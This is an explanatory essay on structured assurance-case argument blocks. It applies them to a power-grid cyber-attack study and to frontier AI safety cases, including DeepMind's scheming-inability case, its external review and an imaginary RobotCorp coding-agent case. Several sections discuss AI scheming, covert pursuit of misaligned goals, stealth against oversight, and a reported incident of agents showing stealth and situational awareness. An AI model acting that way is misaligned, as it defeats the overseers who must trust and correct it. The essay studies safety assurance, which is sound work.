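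While looking for evidence that the usage model was realistic, the team found that it was not. Each load in the model always consumed the same amount of power, whereas real consumption rises and falls. This matters because a network copes with the loss of a generator by using spare capacity. Suppose the generators can supply 11,000 megawatts and consumers need 10,000. Losing an 800-megawatt generator still leaves enough power. If demand rises to 10,800 megawatts on a winter evening, the same loss leaves the network 600 megawatts short.

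Netkachova and colleagues explain that they simplified the model because power utilities, which are outside the model, manage these fluctuations. That reason does not make the model realistic, but their published diagram still shows evidence supporting the claim "Model of the system use is realistic". In Assurance 2.0, an open defeater on that claim would leave the top claim unsupported.

The team might still have justified the step with a weaker side-claim, that the model loses at least as much power as the real network would. That is enough to support an upper limit on losses. Setting constant demand at the real peak might achieve this, but the team would have to show that it did, because demand that is lower overall but concentrated in one region could still overload a line.

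Netkachov describes Nordic32 as a model of the Swedish transmission network, to which research projects later added a control system and failure rates. The substitution therefore leads from a simulation to a reference design, not to a system that operates "in real life". A conclusion about the Swedish grid would need another substitution, with its own side-claim that the grid matches Nordic32.

The simulation also simplifies the physics. Netkachov, Popov and Salako (2019), in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Efficacy of Defence-in-Depth in Critical Infrastructures*, calculate power flows with a direct-current approximation, although the grid carries alternating current. The approximation treats voltages as constant, so it cannot reproduce a blackout that begins with falling voltage. The model also treats everyone behind a substation as one load, so it can show whether a town has power 99%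 of the time but not whether each household does.

Comparing the model with a working network would help show whether these simplifications matter. Netkachov calls such validation "the central problem" in this kind of assessment. Engineers can usually compare a model with the real system under normal conditions, but they may have no record of the attacks they want to study. They then have to assume that a model that is accurate under normal conditions is also accurate during an attack.

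**The environment model.** One item of evidence for the models is a 2008 paper by Ten, Liu and Manimaran, from which the team adapted its attacker. The paper provides a published precedent for the attacker but doesn't show that the adapted version is realistic. One important difference is that Ten and colleagues assumed a successful attacker disconnects everything in a substation. Netkachov and colleagues consider this extreme, so their attacker affects only one element at a time.

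The 2019 study offers some later support. Netkachov and colleagues adjusted an abstract model of attacks until the network behaved much as it did under a more detailed model. This suggests that a useful model can leave out many details of an attack, but they compared only the two models and used no data from real attacks.

The platform is the best-supported part of the case. Because the team had to justify it, they analysed it thoroughly and produced a validation report. In his thesis, Netkachov also checked several programs for calculating power flows against each other and against published examples. Such checks can show that the software solves its equations correctly, but not that the equations describe the network well enough.

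The side-claim for dividing the models is that "adequacy distributes over the decomposition". Netkachova and colleagues deal with interactions between the models in the platform part of the case, because combining models is one of the platform's functions. But software can combine models correctly and still miss a connection that nobody has included. Suppose attackers prefer cold evenings, when demand is highest. A usage model with realistic demand and an attack model with the right number of attacks might both seem adequate, but if the simulation chose attack times at random, it would rarely combine an attack with peak demand.

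### How much the blocks helped

Netkachova and colleagues conclude that the blocks helped them understand the main issues and decide how to gain confidence in the results. To support the side-claim about their choice of attacks, they went back to their documents and to outside sources. Supporting the side-claim about the model revealed the constant demand and led to the validation report. Their account is more credible because they report a flaw in their own model.

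However, they were assessing their own method. Netkachova and Bloomfield had proposed the blocks, and Popov and Netkachov had worked on the simulations. The team describes no independent review of the case and no comparison with another team that studied the same network without blocks. A power engineer might have questioned the constant demand after reading an ordinary description of the model. Even with the blocks, the team left hidden attacks out of the case, though two of its members had already simulated them.

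### What the case established

Two side-claims needed for the top claim remained open. The team had not shown that its attacks were representative of the possible attacks, and it planned to keep investigating which attackers to consider. It had also not shown that the model was equivalent to the network, and had found one reason to think it was not. The side-claim that adequacy distributes over the models had no separate support. The choice of power and availability as the critical properties was better supported because it came from consumers' requirements, though consumers may also care how long each interruption lasts.

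The case therefore showed, at most, that a model with constant demand stays within two limits when a simulated attacker switches off one element at a time. It did not show that Nordic32 is reliable under cyber-attack.

Readers can only partly check even this narrower conclusion. Netkachova and colleagues report that the simulation results support both limits, but they give no figures for either. The two 2014 studies report the power supplied to the whole network, which allows a rough check of the 20% limit. Readers cannot check the 99% limit because the studies do not report how often each load had power.

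## The blocks in safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, depend heavily on tests because developers cannot account for what their models can do as well as power engineers can describe how a transmission line works. Developers can argue that a model could not cause some harm even without safeguards (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent the harm (a control argument), or that the model would not cause the harm even if it could (a trustworthiness argument). Most of the published work that applies the blocks to frontier AI began with inability arguments.

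### The 2024 cyber template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute sketched an argument that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. They relied mainly on decomposition and substitution. These are the main steps, with the block that best fits each:

| Block | Claim | Support | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
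| Decomposition | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. | It does not help people carry out conventional attacks, and it poses no risk of novel ones. | Every attack is either conventional or novel. |
| Decomposition | It does not help people carry out conventional attacks. | It does not help in any of the listed scenarios. | The developer has chosen the right scenarios. |
| Substitution | In one scenario, it cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a trainee. | It cannot score above set thresholds on two groups of test tasks. | The tasks and thresholds are adequate. |
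| Decomposition | It cannot score above the thresholds. | It cannot do so in any of several kinds of test. | The developer has chosen the right kinds of test. |
| Substitution | It cannot score above the thresholds in one kind of test. | It did not do so when the developer tested it. | The test drew out the model's full ability. |
| Evidence incorporation | It did not score above the thresholds. | Test results and an independent check of them | None |

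The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system. The side-claim that justifies substituting these exercises for real attacks has to hold in only one direction. Any model that could raise a non-expert to a trainee's level in a real attack must also score above a threshold on the exercises. The argument would still be sound if a model did well on the exercises but was useless to real attackers.

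The researchers divide this side-claim into the adequacy of the tasks and the adequacy of the thresholds, and assume without evidence that nothing else matters. Yet one of their own defeaters concerns how developers combine the scores. A model might fall just short of both thresholds and still be useful to a novice who needs a little help with each group of tasks. The researchers also assume without evidence that they have listed every important reason why a test might understate a model's ability.

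The claim that every attack is conventional or novel needs no evidence, because "novel" covers whatever is not conventional. As with any "everything else" branch, the claim about novel attacks is the harder one to support. The researchers rest it directly on evidence that the developer would watch for such attacks, revise the safety case and withdraw the model in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object to linking claims to evidence without an argument, and here the missing argument makes it harder to see that the evidence does not match the claim. A quick response may limit the harm from a novel attack, but it does not show that the model poses no risk of one. Relying on the developer's response is also a control argument, although the safety case is an inability case.

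The researchers did not give "unacceptable risk" a number, because they thought nobody could yet evaluate numerical limits reliably for frontier AI. Their outline of a wider case divides the overall risk among fields such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Its side-claim has to state that the list of fields is complete and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The second part is hard to check without numbers for the individual risks and the overall limit.

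### Confidence in the template's steps

In February 2025, a team from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce expanded the branch on novel attacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They used invented details to argue that the developer would withdraw the model within a week and that a novel attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time.

One step supports the claim that staff would take the model offline within a day of the safety case failing. The evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. The team's defeater for the side-claim is that the company might not follow the procedure under pressure.

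Another step uses substitution to conclude that a novel attack using AI will not cause more than $1 billion of harm in a week, because no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of losses in the week after its detection. Writing the step out exposes two weaknesses. The record of earlier attacks may be a poor guide, because the case has to assess the difference that AI makes to an attack. The historical figure also leaves out losses before detection, when an attack may do most of its damage, whereas the developer's week starts with the attack itself.

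The team then calculated confidence in the claim about withdrawal within a week, which depends on three items of evidence and four side-claims. With illustrative figures, the product rule gave about 20% and the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero. To reach 95% under either rule, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3% confidence (for the product rule, 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The team expected confidence that high to be extremely difficult to reach, and this was only a fragment of a larger case.

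They also asked 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Each copy played an expert in some field. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven defeaters and 19% for the other. If the defeaters were independent, the chance that none held would be about 1 in 3,700. The estimates barely changed when the team repeated the exercise, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be.

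Practitioners seem to distrust such figures. In a study the team cites, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had a positive view.

### When inability arguments stop working

The template's central premise, that the model is too weak at hacking, becomes harder to defend as models improve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concludes that such inability arguments will probably not remain viable for the most capable systems. As evidence, it cites the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

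A developer of such a system could still draw the same diagram, and the steps would still fit together. But if the model scored above the thresholds, the test results at the bottom would contradict the claim above them. The developer would then have to replace the inability argument with one about control or trustworthiness.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

An AI model is scheming if it intentionally and covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with its developer's intentions. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes DeepMind's aim as showing that the model lacks the necessary abilities, which avoids the harder problem of showing that it has the right goals. DeepMind expected the conclusion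 to hold for the model's immediate successors over the following four months.

Let H mean that a misaligned model causes severe harm, S that it is as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness. DeepMind's argument then has this form, where ∨ means "or":

H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

Therefore ¬H

This is valid. If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. The reviewers' objection that one ability might be enough is therefore an objection to the first premise and not to the logic. Their repair, in which the developer shows that the model lacks both abilities, works with a weaker first premise, that severe harm requires at least one of them:

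H → (S ∨ A)

¬S ∧ ¬A

Therefore ¬H

Even the weaker premise is doubtful if H covers every kind of severe harm. The reviewers describe cases in which a model might need neither ability, for example because an employee had mistakenly given it too much access. They also recommend narrowing the top claim to scheming, which would exclude those cases.

### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact, City St George's and SaferAI, a nonprofit. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Two later checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team also examined the cited literature, weighed the test results, looked for other ways the model could cause harm and wrote counter-cases.

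DeepMind clarified the meaning of the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft. As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This assumption makes the case partly a control argument, because the conclusion depends on how DeepMind oversees the model as well as on what the model can do.

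The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as research. The model's documentation cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers chose to judge the case by the standards of a deployment decision. Some of their complaints, such as the lack of a full record of hazards, matter much less if DeepMind meant only to demonstrate a method. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and some of its own doubts more explicitly than most developers do.

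### The verdict on each step

Many of the structural faults came from leaving out parts that the block rules require. DeepMind attached evidence directly to claims and omitted the side-claims. It also did not precisely define "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness", so the case lacked the concretions needed to make its claims testable.

In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as harm that significantly affects humanity and had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold, so they chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included its tools and memory.

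This table gives their verdicts on the main steps:

| Claim | DeepMind's support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled humans. | Ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, and companies will oversee AI at least as well. | Not established |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness. | Expert consensus, with two works cited | The works show that awareness matters for scheming, but not how much is necessary. |
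| The stealth tests reflect the ability needed for real scheming. | The design of five tests | Moderate support |
| The model does worse than humans on those tests. | Test results | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans. | The tests and their results | Weak support |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness. | The design of eleven tests | Weak support |
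| The model fails the awareness tests. | Test results | Moderate support |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness. | The tests and their results | Weak support |

The reviewers had more confidence in the measured claims than in the useful claims that DeepMind drew from them. They mostly doubted the substitution from a model's behaviour in a test to its abilities in use. There was also less evidence than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, and two others counted weakly against DeepMind's claim.

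The reviewers reached these verdicts by weighing the evidence as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but in words rather than numbers, which they thought would be too subjective. The two people who did this found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the output was not directly useful.

The reviewers offer two main historical examples against the claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

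The first example refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it, but the second falls short of the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about what someone could do deliberately and covertly. DeepMind could exclude them by limiting the claim to sabotage, but it would then need evidence about sabotage, and the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees.

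### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They did not try to show that the model would cause severe harm.

The first is that DeepMind relied too heavily on tests of behaviour. Six separate arguments support it, joined by "or", so a single good one is enough. In one, the reviewers point out that safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. No known method can establish such a low probability through testing alone when engineers cannot see how the system works. This argument is strong, but it would defeat almost any safety case for a current frontier model. The reviewers attribute the gaps they found to the state of the field.

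In the second counter-case, the reviewers challenge the comparison between overseeing AI and overseeing employees, since the two differ in speed and scale. In the third, they argue that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. For example, developers update their models between major releases, and results for one version support a claim about the next only if somebody controls and retests the changes. Applying one version's results to the next is a substitution, and DeepMind had not given it a side-claim.

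The reviewers did not calculate confidence in the top claim, because the case still had unresolved defeaters.

### RobotCorp's budget for harm

In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reported a trial in which a team wrote a safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary DeepMind customer that makes robots to work alongside people, for example in car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The team's main purpose was to find out how to judge whether decision-makers understand a safety case well enough to rely on it.

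They first considered reusing DeepMind's argument, but it did not fit because it assumed DeepMind's own oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. Its $1 billion threshold was also far too high for a company that wanted to keep losses from the agent's code below $10 million.

The team therefore began with a concretion, defining "unacceptable harm" as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products. Exact wording makes mistakes easier to find. For example, under this definition an accident that injures one worker is acceptable, although RobotCorp's own requirements call for a very low risk of physical harm to employees.

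The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Nobody derived this number, which the team lists as an open defeater. The limit may also be less strict than it looks. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every three months for ten years, and each period carried the full permitted risk, the total risk would be about 1 in 250.

Two decompositions divide the limit among three sources of harm:

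| Source of harm | Share of the limit | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |
| All three | 1 in 10,000 | |

Three-quarters of the permitted risk is therefore the subject of other cases, which the team left outside the project.

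The side-claim is that every possible harm belongs to exactly one branch, so that the author can add the shares. A harm with several causes goes to the branch for its main cause. The team notes that nobody has tried this rule on mixed cases, such as an employee with bad intentions who also benefits from the agent's mistake.

The condition is stricter than the arithmetic requires, because adding the shares gives an upper limit even if the branches overlap, as with the sum-of-doubts rule. If two branches count the same harm, the total is too high, which errs on the side of caution. The dangerous error is to leave a harm out of every branch because the writers of each case assume that another case covers it. A reviewer should therefore focus more on whether every harm is counted than on whether any is counted twice.

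Adding up the numbers also reveals a fault further down the argument. The team divides harm from scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through RobotCorp's other systems. They have not set the two shares, but the branch for the robots' software already uses the whole 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming. If the other branch used the same amount, the overall limit would rise to 1 in 8,000. Nobody could have found this fault by addition if the limit had been qualitative, as it is in the cyber template.

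### Substituting AI for people

The RobotCorp team rewrote DeepMind's argument so that each substitution was explicit. They then looked for simplifications that were not literally true but were close enough to the truth for the decision. They examined four candidates:

- Oversight works as well on AI as it does on people.
- Human stealth is a good guide to AI stealth.
- Situational awareness consists of three particular abilities.
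- A model without stealth and situational awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm.

None of the four passed. The third is a decomposition whose completeness nobody had shown, and the others are substitutions without adequate support.

The team withdrew the substitution about oversight because they concluded that it gave the case no protection. It included no number, and no measurement could be evidence for or against it. They replaced it with oversight measures that engineers could test, although the team had not yet set the required level of performance.

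Most of the evidence for the new claims does not exist yet, and the team does not present the case as valid at this stage. Partly for that reason, they changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. They also kept DeepMind's argument as one of several lines of support, although they describe it as flawed and plan to remove it.

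### What experts would have found anyway

Stephen Barrett led the 2025 analysis, the review and the trial. Bloomfield, who helped invent the blocks, took part in the review and the trial. None of these projects compared a team that used the blocks with one that did not, so the evidence about what the blocks contributed is indirect.

When the reviewers first read DeepMind's case, they already had, between them, many of the doubts they later developed. Those with more experience of AI and safety assurance found faults more readily. This suggests that experts would have found many of the listed problems without the blocks. But the reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so they may already have been looking for missing side-claims. The structured work also left some early doubts undeveloped, including that DeepMind had considered whether the model could scheme but not how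 likely it was to do so, and that it had treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing.

The final list has 20 defeaters, ten of which the reviewers credit to DeepMind. Those ten concern the comparison with human employees and the quality of the tests, subjects DeepMind's researchers knew well. None concerns the breadth of the top claim or the way the two abilities combine. The reviewers found faults in both by asking whether each claim followed from the ones below it, so requiring deduction seems to have helped. Having exactly five types of step probably mattered less, because a careful logician could ask the same question about an argument in any notation.

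Of the individual blocks, substitution made the clearest contribution. DeepMind had compared AI with human employees, and it kept the comparison despite acknowledging that AI differs from them in speed and opportunity. When the RobotCorp team wrote the comparison as a substitution with its own side-claim, they had to say what would support it. They found nothing, and the substitution was withdrawn.

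The blocks did less to help people notice what was missing from a list. The CrowdStrike example came from knowledge of the software industry. The RobotCorp team overlooked another possibility, that the agent might be a bad influence on the company's own staff, until they compared their finished draft with British government guidance on employees who misuse their access.

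## Whether five types are enough

Whether five types are enough depends on what people want from them. The blocks might express every argument an assurance case needs and still include a type that authors could do without. Even a set with no gaps or redundant types might do little to help authors choose the next step or reviewers find mistakes. Logic can largely settle what the blocks can express and whether any is redundant, but only experience and experiments can show whether they help authors and reviewers.

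### When either of two arguments would do

Suppose two unrelated tools each prove that a shutdown program never divides by zero, and either proof would be enough by itself. An ordinary decomposition joins its subclaims with "and", so both must be true. If someone finds a bug in one tool and attaches a defeater to that proof, the parent claim becomes unsupported, even though the other proof is unaffected. The case's author can't attach the proofs as two separate arguments either, because Netkachova and colleagues' rules for joining blocks allow only one argument per claim.

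In their report on defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues explain how the "or" form of decomposition works:

(S ∧ (P₁ ∨ P₂)) → C

With "or", the parent claim C is true if the side-claim S and at least one of the subclaims are true. This describes the two proofs correctly, but it also lets the author complete one and abandon the other. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend "and" even when an author offers a second argument for assessors who may dislike the first. When the aim is to support a claim rather than refute one, they find "or" appropriate only in templates. For example, a template might state that a light bulb will last long enough if it is an LED or if its label guarantees 10,000 hours. Users of the template complete only the branch that fits their bulb.

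An author with two arguments that are each sufficient must therefore choose between joining them with "and", which hides that one would be enough, and joining them with "or", which removes the obligation to finish both. Bloomfield and Rushby use "and" and account for the overlap in their confidence calculation, where they multiply the doubts that each argument leaves. A reader who looks only at how the claims connect can't tell whether losing one argument would destroy the case for the parent claim or only weaken it.

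It would be a mistake to use "or" for backup equipment, even though it seems to fit there as well. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps and needs only one. If the author writes "pump A works or pump B works" and then argues only about pump A, the case doesn't show that the plant is safe if pump A fails. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend three subclaims joined by "and": the plant is safe when both pumps work, when only A works and when only B works. The subclaim about both pumps is necessary because they might interfere with each other, for instance by together drawing enough current to trip a circuit breaker. None of the three subclaims covers the failure of both pumps, so the side-claim has to rule that out.

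### Complying with a standard

An author can argue that a program is safe because its developers complied with DO-178C. A substitution leads from the compliance claim to the safety claim, and a decomposition below it splits the compliance claim by DO-178C objective. DO-178C doesn't justify the side-claim that the substitution needs.

A different drawback of the decomposition is that it treats every objective as equally necessary. Rushby studied the section of DO-178C on reviewing a program's general requirements. Some of its objectives are directly about whether the requirements match what the whole system needs, but five others are not, including the objective that the requirements be verifiable. Requirements can be correct even if nobody can verify them, so Rushby suggests treating some of these five as "confidence claims", which make people surer that the engineers did the main checks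 properly.

If the author joins a confidence claim to the other objectives with "and", the confidence claim becomes a condition of safety when it is only a helpful extra. It fits better as support for a separate claim that the checks were reliable. The author then has to work out what each objective is for, which takes longer but produces a better argument.

A regulator may want both a safety argument and a demonstration of compliance, and the two will share much of their evidence. Someone writing an assurance case for a drone, for example, can argue for its safety directly and add a table to the notes of the compliance claim, linking each of the standard's objectives to the part of the safety argument that meets it. The software for Assurance 2.0 can display these links but ignores them when it assesses the argument, so this part of the reasoning stays outside the blocks. The writer can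 add any unmet objectives as defeaters.

Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines. An author could then cite the standard's reasons in the side-claim.

### Weighing risk against cost

Three blocks can express the argument that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A concretion restates "as low as reasonably practicable" as the claim that every further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. A decomposition splits this claim into one claim per precaution, and a calculation compares the cost and benefit of each precaution.

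The decomposition can fail if precautions work together. Suppose a gas detector and an automatic valve cost £200,000 each. The detector alone would prevent £20,000 of harm, because operators could rarely close the pipe by hand in time. The valve alone would also prevent £20,000 of harm, because it would usually close too late without a detector to trigger it. Each costs ten times its benefit, so a company could argue for rejecting both. But if the pair would prevent £400,000 of harm, their combined cost only equals their benefit. The author has to consider combinations of precautions, just as they do with hazards.

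Even a sound version of this argument leaves out part of the judgement. Every claim must be true or false, so the author needs a cut-off for "grossly". If the cut-off is three times the benefit, a precaution that costs 2.9 times its benefit is compulsory and one that costs 3.1 times is optional, although the two are almost equally good value. An assurance case is also an argument for one design. To choose between a cheap design and a safer, more expensive one, managers need an argument for each and then a comparison. The blocks can record that comparison only after somebody has decided how much safety is worth.

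### Refuting an objection

Suppose an electrician installs a light and argues that it works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A critic objects that the bulb works now but will soon wear out. The electrician refutes the objection by pointing out that the bulb is a long-life LED.

None of the five blocks is designed to show that a claim is false. They use true claims to support the claims above them, and an author can't simply reverse that inference. "If the vessel stays below 500 degrees, it will not burst" doesn't imply that the vessel will burst above 500 degrees. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat a parent claim as unsupported, rather than false, when one of its subclaims turns out to be false.

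The exact defeater was added to express refutations. Its claim is the negation of the claim it points to. For example, if "the bulb has a long life" is true, then "the bulb will soon wear out" is false. By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby counted the exact defeater as a sixth type of block.

The sixth type is useful, but an author could reach the same conclusions without it by writing the negation into the claim. "The bulb will not soon wear out" can rest on "The bulb is an LED" through an ordinary substitution. The same is true of a longer refutation. Let B, W and R mean that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are faulty:

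¬(B ∨ W ∨ R) is equivalent to ¬B ∧ ¬W ∧ ¬R

Refuting every reason why the light might be faulty is logically the same as showing that each part is in order, as long as the list of reasons is complete. But the five-block version leaves out the history, so a later reviewer sees that the bulb will last but not that someone once doubted it. The software also can't tell from ordinary sentences that one claim contradicts another, so authors need a way to mark the contradiction.

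### Could authors manage with fewer?

Bloomfield and colleagues' software uses the same rule for concretion, substitution, calculation and ordinary decomposition: the parent claim is true if the subclaims and the side-claim are true. Only evidence incorporation has a different rule, because the software must check that the evidence is present. For the logic alone, two of the original five types would be enough, one for reasoning and one for evidence.

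Concretion is especially easy to treat as substitution. Suppose an author supports "The vessel never gets too hot" with "The vessel never exceeds 500 degrees". This is a concretion if "too hot" means above 500 degrees, and a substitution if the author is replacing one property of the vessel with another. In either case, the side-claim could be that temperatures up to 500 degrees do not damage the vessel.

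Once the author has written that side-claim, a reviewer has to check the same things whatever the step is called. But the name may influence what the author writes, because calling the step a concretion could let an author present a factual claim as a choice of words. Someone who thinks of 500 degrees as a definition might write only that the regulator accepts this limit, while someone who thinks of it as a substitute for damage is more likely to look for tests of the steel.

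Calculation is harder to treat as a kind of decomposition. The average time to retrieve data depends partly on how often the data are in the cache, but that frequency isn't part of the retrieval time in the way that a wheel is part of a car. Still, the two types overlap in practice. One step in the HARMONICS case for a nuclear shutdown system is called "Decomposition by sources of doubt and calculation of overall doubt", and Rushby counts it as a decomposition. The step's side-claim is that the engineers have identified the sources of doubt and that adding the doubts is conservative.

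The step needs both halves of that side-claim, whether it is labelled a decomposition or a calculation. The first half, that no source of doubt is missing, is typical of a decomposition, and the second, that the addition is justified, is typical of a calculation. An author who thought of the step as only one of these types might forget the half typical of the other.

### Complete because the types are so general

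The set's completeness is not much of an achievement if almost any reasoning with one subclaim can pass as a substitution and almost any with several can pass as a decomposition. Even a weak analogy can be drawn as a substitution, though the author may be unable to support its side-claim.

This objection is correct about expression. It also explains why finding that the blocks cover a new subject is weak evidence for them.

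A more useful test is how much of the side-claim an author can write after choosing a type of step. The prompts become more specific as the type becomes narrower:

| What the author has chosen | What the side-claim should cover |
|---|---|
| A step with several subclaims | Together, the subclaims imply the parent claim. |
| Decomposition | The list is complete, and the property holds for the whole if the subclaims hold for the parts. |
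| Decomposition by hazard | Engineers have found every hazard, and the subclaims cover hazards that occur together. |
| Decomposition by hazard, using a theory of chemical plants | The theory applies to this plant, and engineers have checked for the leaks, fires and power failures it describes. |

The first row only repeats the demand for a deductive step. "Decomposition" adds something, but the most useful prompts are in the last two rows. Much of the practical help comes from choices more specific than the five types. Assurance 2.0 keeps its list of blocks short partly by leaving this detail to theories, and specialists can write any number of theories.

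### Longer lists

Adelard's narrower forms of decomposition give an author better prompts than the general type, but a longer list is easier to get wrong. Adelard's list, for example, omitted hazards.

Some combinations of blocks recur so often that authors can treat them as larger units. The simplest is the pair that leads from evidence to a measured claim and then to a useful one. Bloomfield and colleagues include several of these "mini-patterns" in their templates for autonomous systems. In one, an author starts with a claim and a level of confidence in it, perhaps from a statistical test. The author then lists reasons why the assumptions might be wrong, estimates how much doubt they add, and calculates a new level of confidence. The side-claim must justify the calculation method, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as a research topic. In many cases they expect people to judge only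 whether any significant doubt remains.

Such combinations save work without adding anything that the separate blocks couldn't express. But authors may copy a whole combination without checking each step.

The philosopher Douglas Walton instead catalogued dozens of schemes of everyday argument, with critical questions for each. One is the argument from expert opinion. If a valve specialist says that a valve will close in time, the questions include whether she knows this kind of valve, whether other specialists agree with her, and whether she has a reason to be biased, such as being paid by the manufacturer. With blocks, an author would incorporate her statement as evidence and then substitute "the valve will close in time" for "the specialist says so". The author has to answer the same questions to justify the side-claim, but the name "substitution" doesn't suggest them.

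Safety engineers have borrowed this idea. Rushby describes work by Yuan and Kelly on schemes for safety arguments, which also come with critical questions. Catalogues of safety argument patterns cover still larger pieces of reasoning, including the whole argument that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. An author using blocks would have to assemble such an argument from a concretion, a decomposition and several calculations. But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, find very little reported reuse of patterns, especially between organisations. They attribute this mainly to how few people publish their experiences, so engineers may reuse patterns more than is reported.

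*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. The argument types are demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative. In this scheme, an argument can belong to more than one type. For instance, an argument that a new model is no more dangerous than an existing one might be both comparative and risk-based.

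These labels describe the kind of reason an author gives, while the blocks describe how one claim leads to another. The argument about the new model could therefore be comparative in the taxonomy and a substitution in CAE. The taxonomy may help an author think of making a comparison. The substitution block is better for checking the comparison, because it requires the author to state why results for the existing model carry over to the new one.

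### What use of the blocks has shown

Bloomfield and colleagues' templates for autonomous systems cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and later changes to the system. They address this wide range of engineering problems with what they call a "restrictive set" of argument fragments. To keep the templates short, they often omit the side-claims, although they say that a real case would need them. If experts find complete blocks too long for a published template, people writing real cases to a deadline may also leave out the side-claims, which contribute most to making a step sound.

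Authors can also write a structured case with fewer types. *Justifying the Dependability and Security of Business-Critical Blockchain-based Applications* (Piriou, Boudeville and colleagues, 2021) describes CAE as having only three kinds of argument: decomposition, substitution and concretion. Its case concerns an imaginary application that uses a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. The paper divides the claim that the application is dependable and secure into three functions: eventually recording every valid transaction, recording only valid ones, and consistently answering requests to read the record. It then defines "valid" by seven criteria and divides the work of checking them among the system's components.

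Their version keeps side-claims, at least for steps that aren't obvious, so it retains much of what makes the blocks useful. But it has no separate step for connecting evidence to a claim, so nothing prompts an author to explain where a test result came from. It also has no obvious place for arithmetic. Piriou and colleagues note that some methods for reaching agreement between computers work only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty or dishonest, so a system needs at least four computers to tolerate one that is. An author limited to their three types would have to present this calculation as one of them.

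A list of block types doesn't determine which functions an application should be divided into. Piriou and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need functions beyond those in their template, such as protecting confidential data. An author who omits that function could follow the template correctly and still describe an application as secure when anyone can read its records.

Chen, Deng and Du (2023) go further and reduce a case to claims and evidence. Their program, Trusta, stores the arguments as descriptions attached to the claims. A language model suggests subclaims, which the user can accept or change, and helps translate claims into formulas. Other software then checks whether the subclaims imply the parent claim.

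Such a check doesn't depend on whether the author considers the step a decomposition, a calculation or another type. If the three subsystems must together respond within 10 milliseconds and nobody has limited the delays between them, the software can find a delay that pushes the total response time over 10 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues report that, in industrial case studies, Trusta quickly found subtle problems that people typically miss. This suggests that where engineers can write claims precisely enough, formulas can replace some of the checking that blocks encourage.

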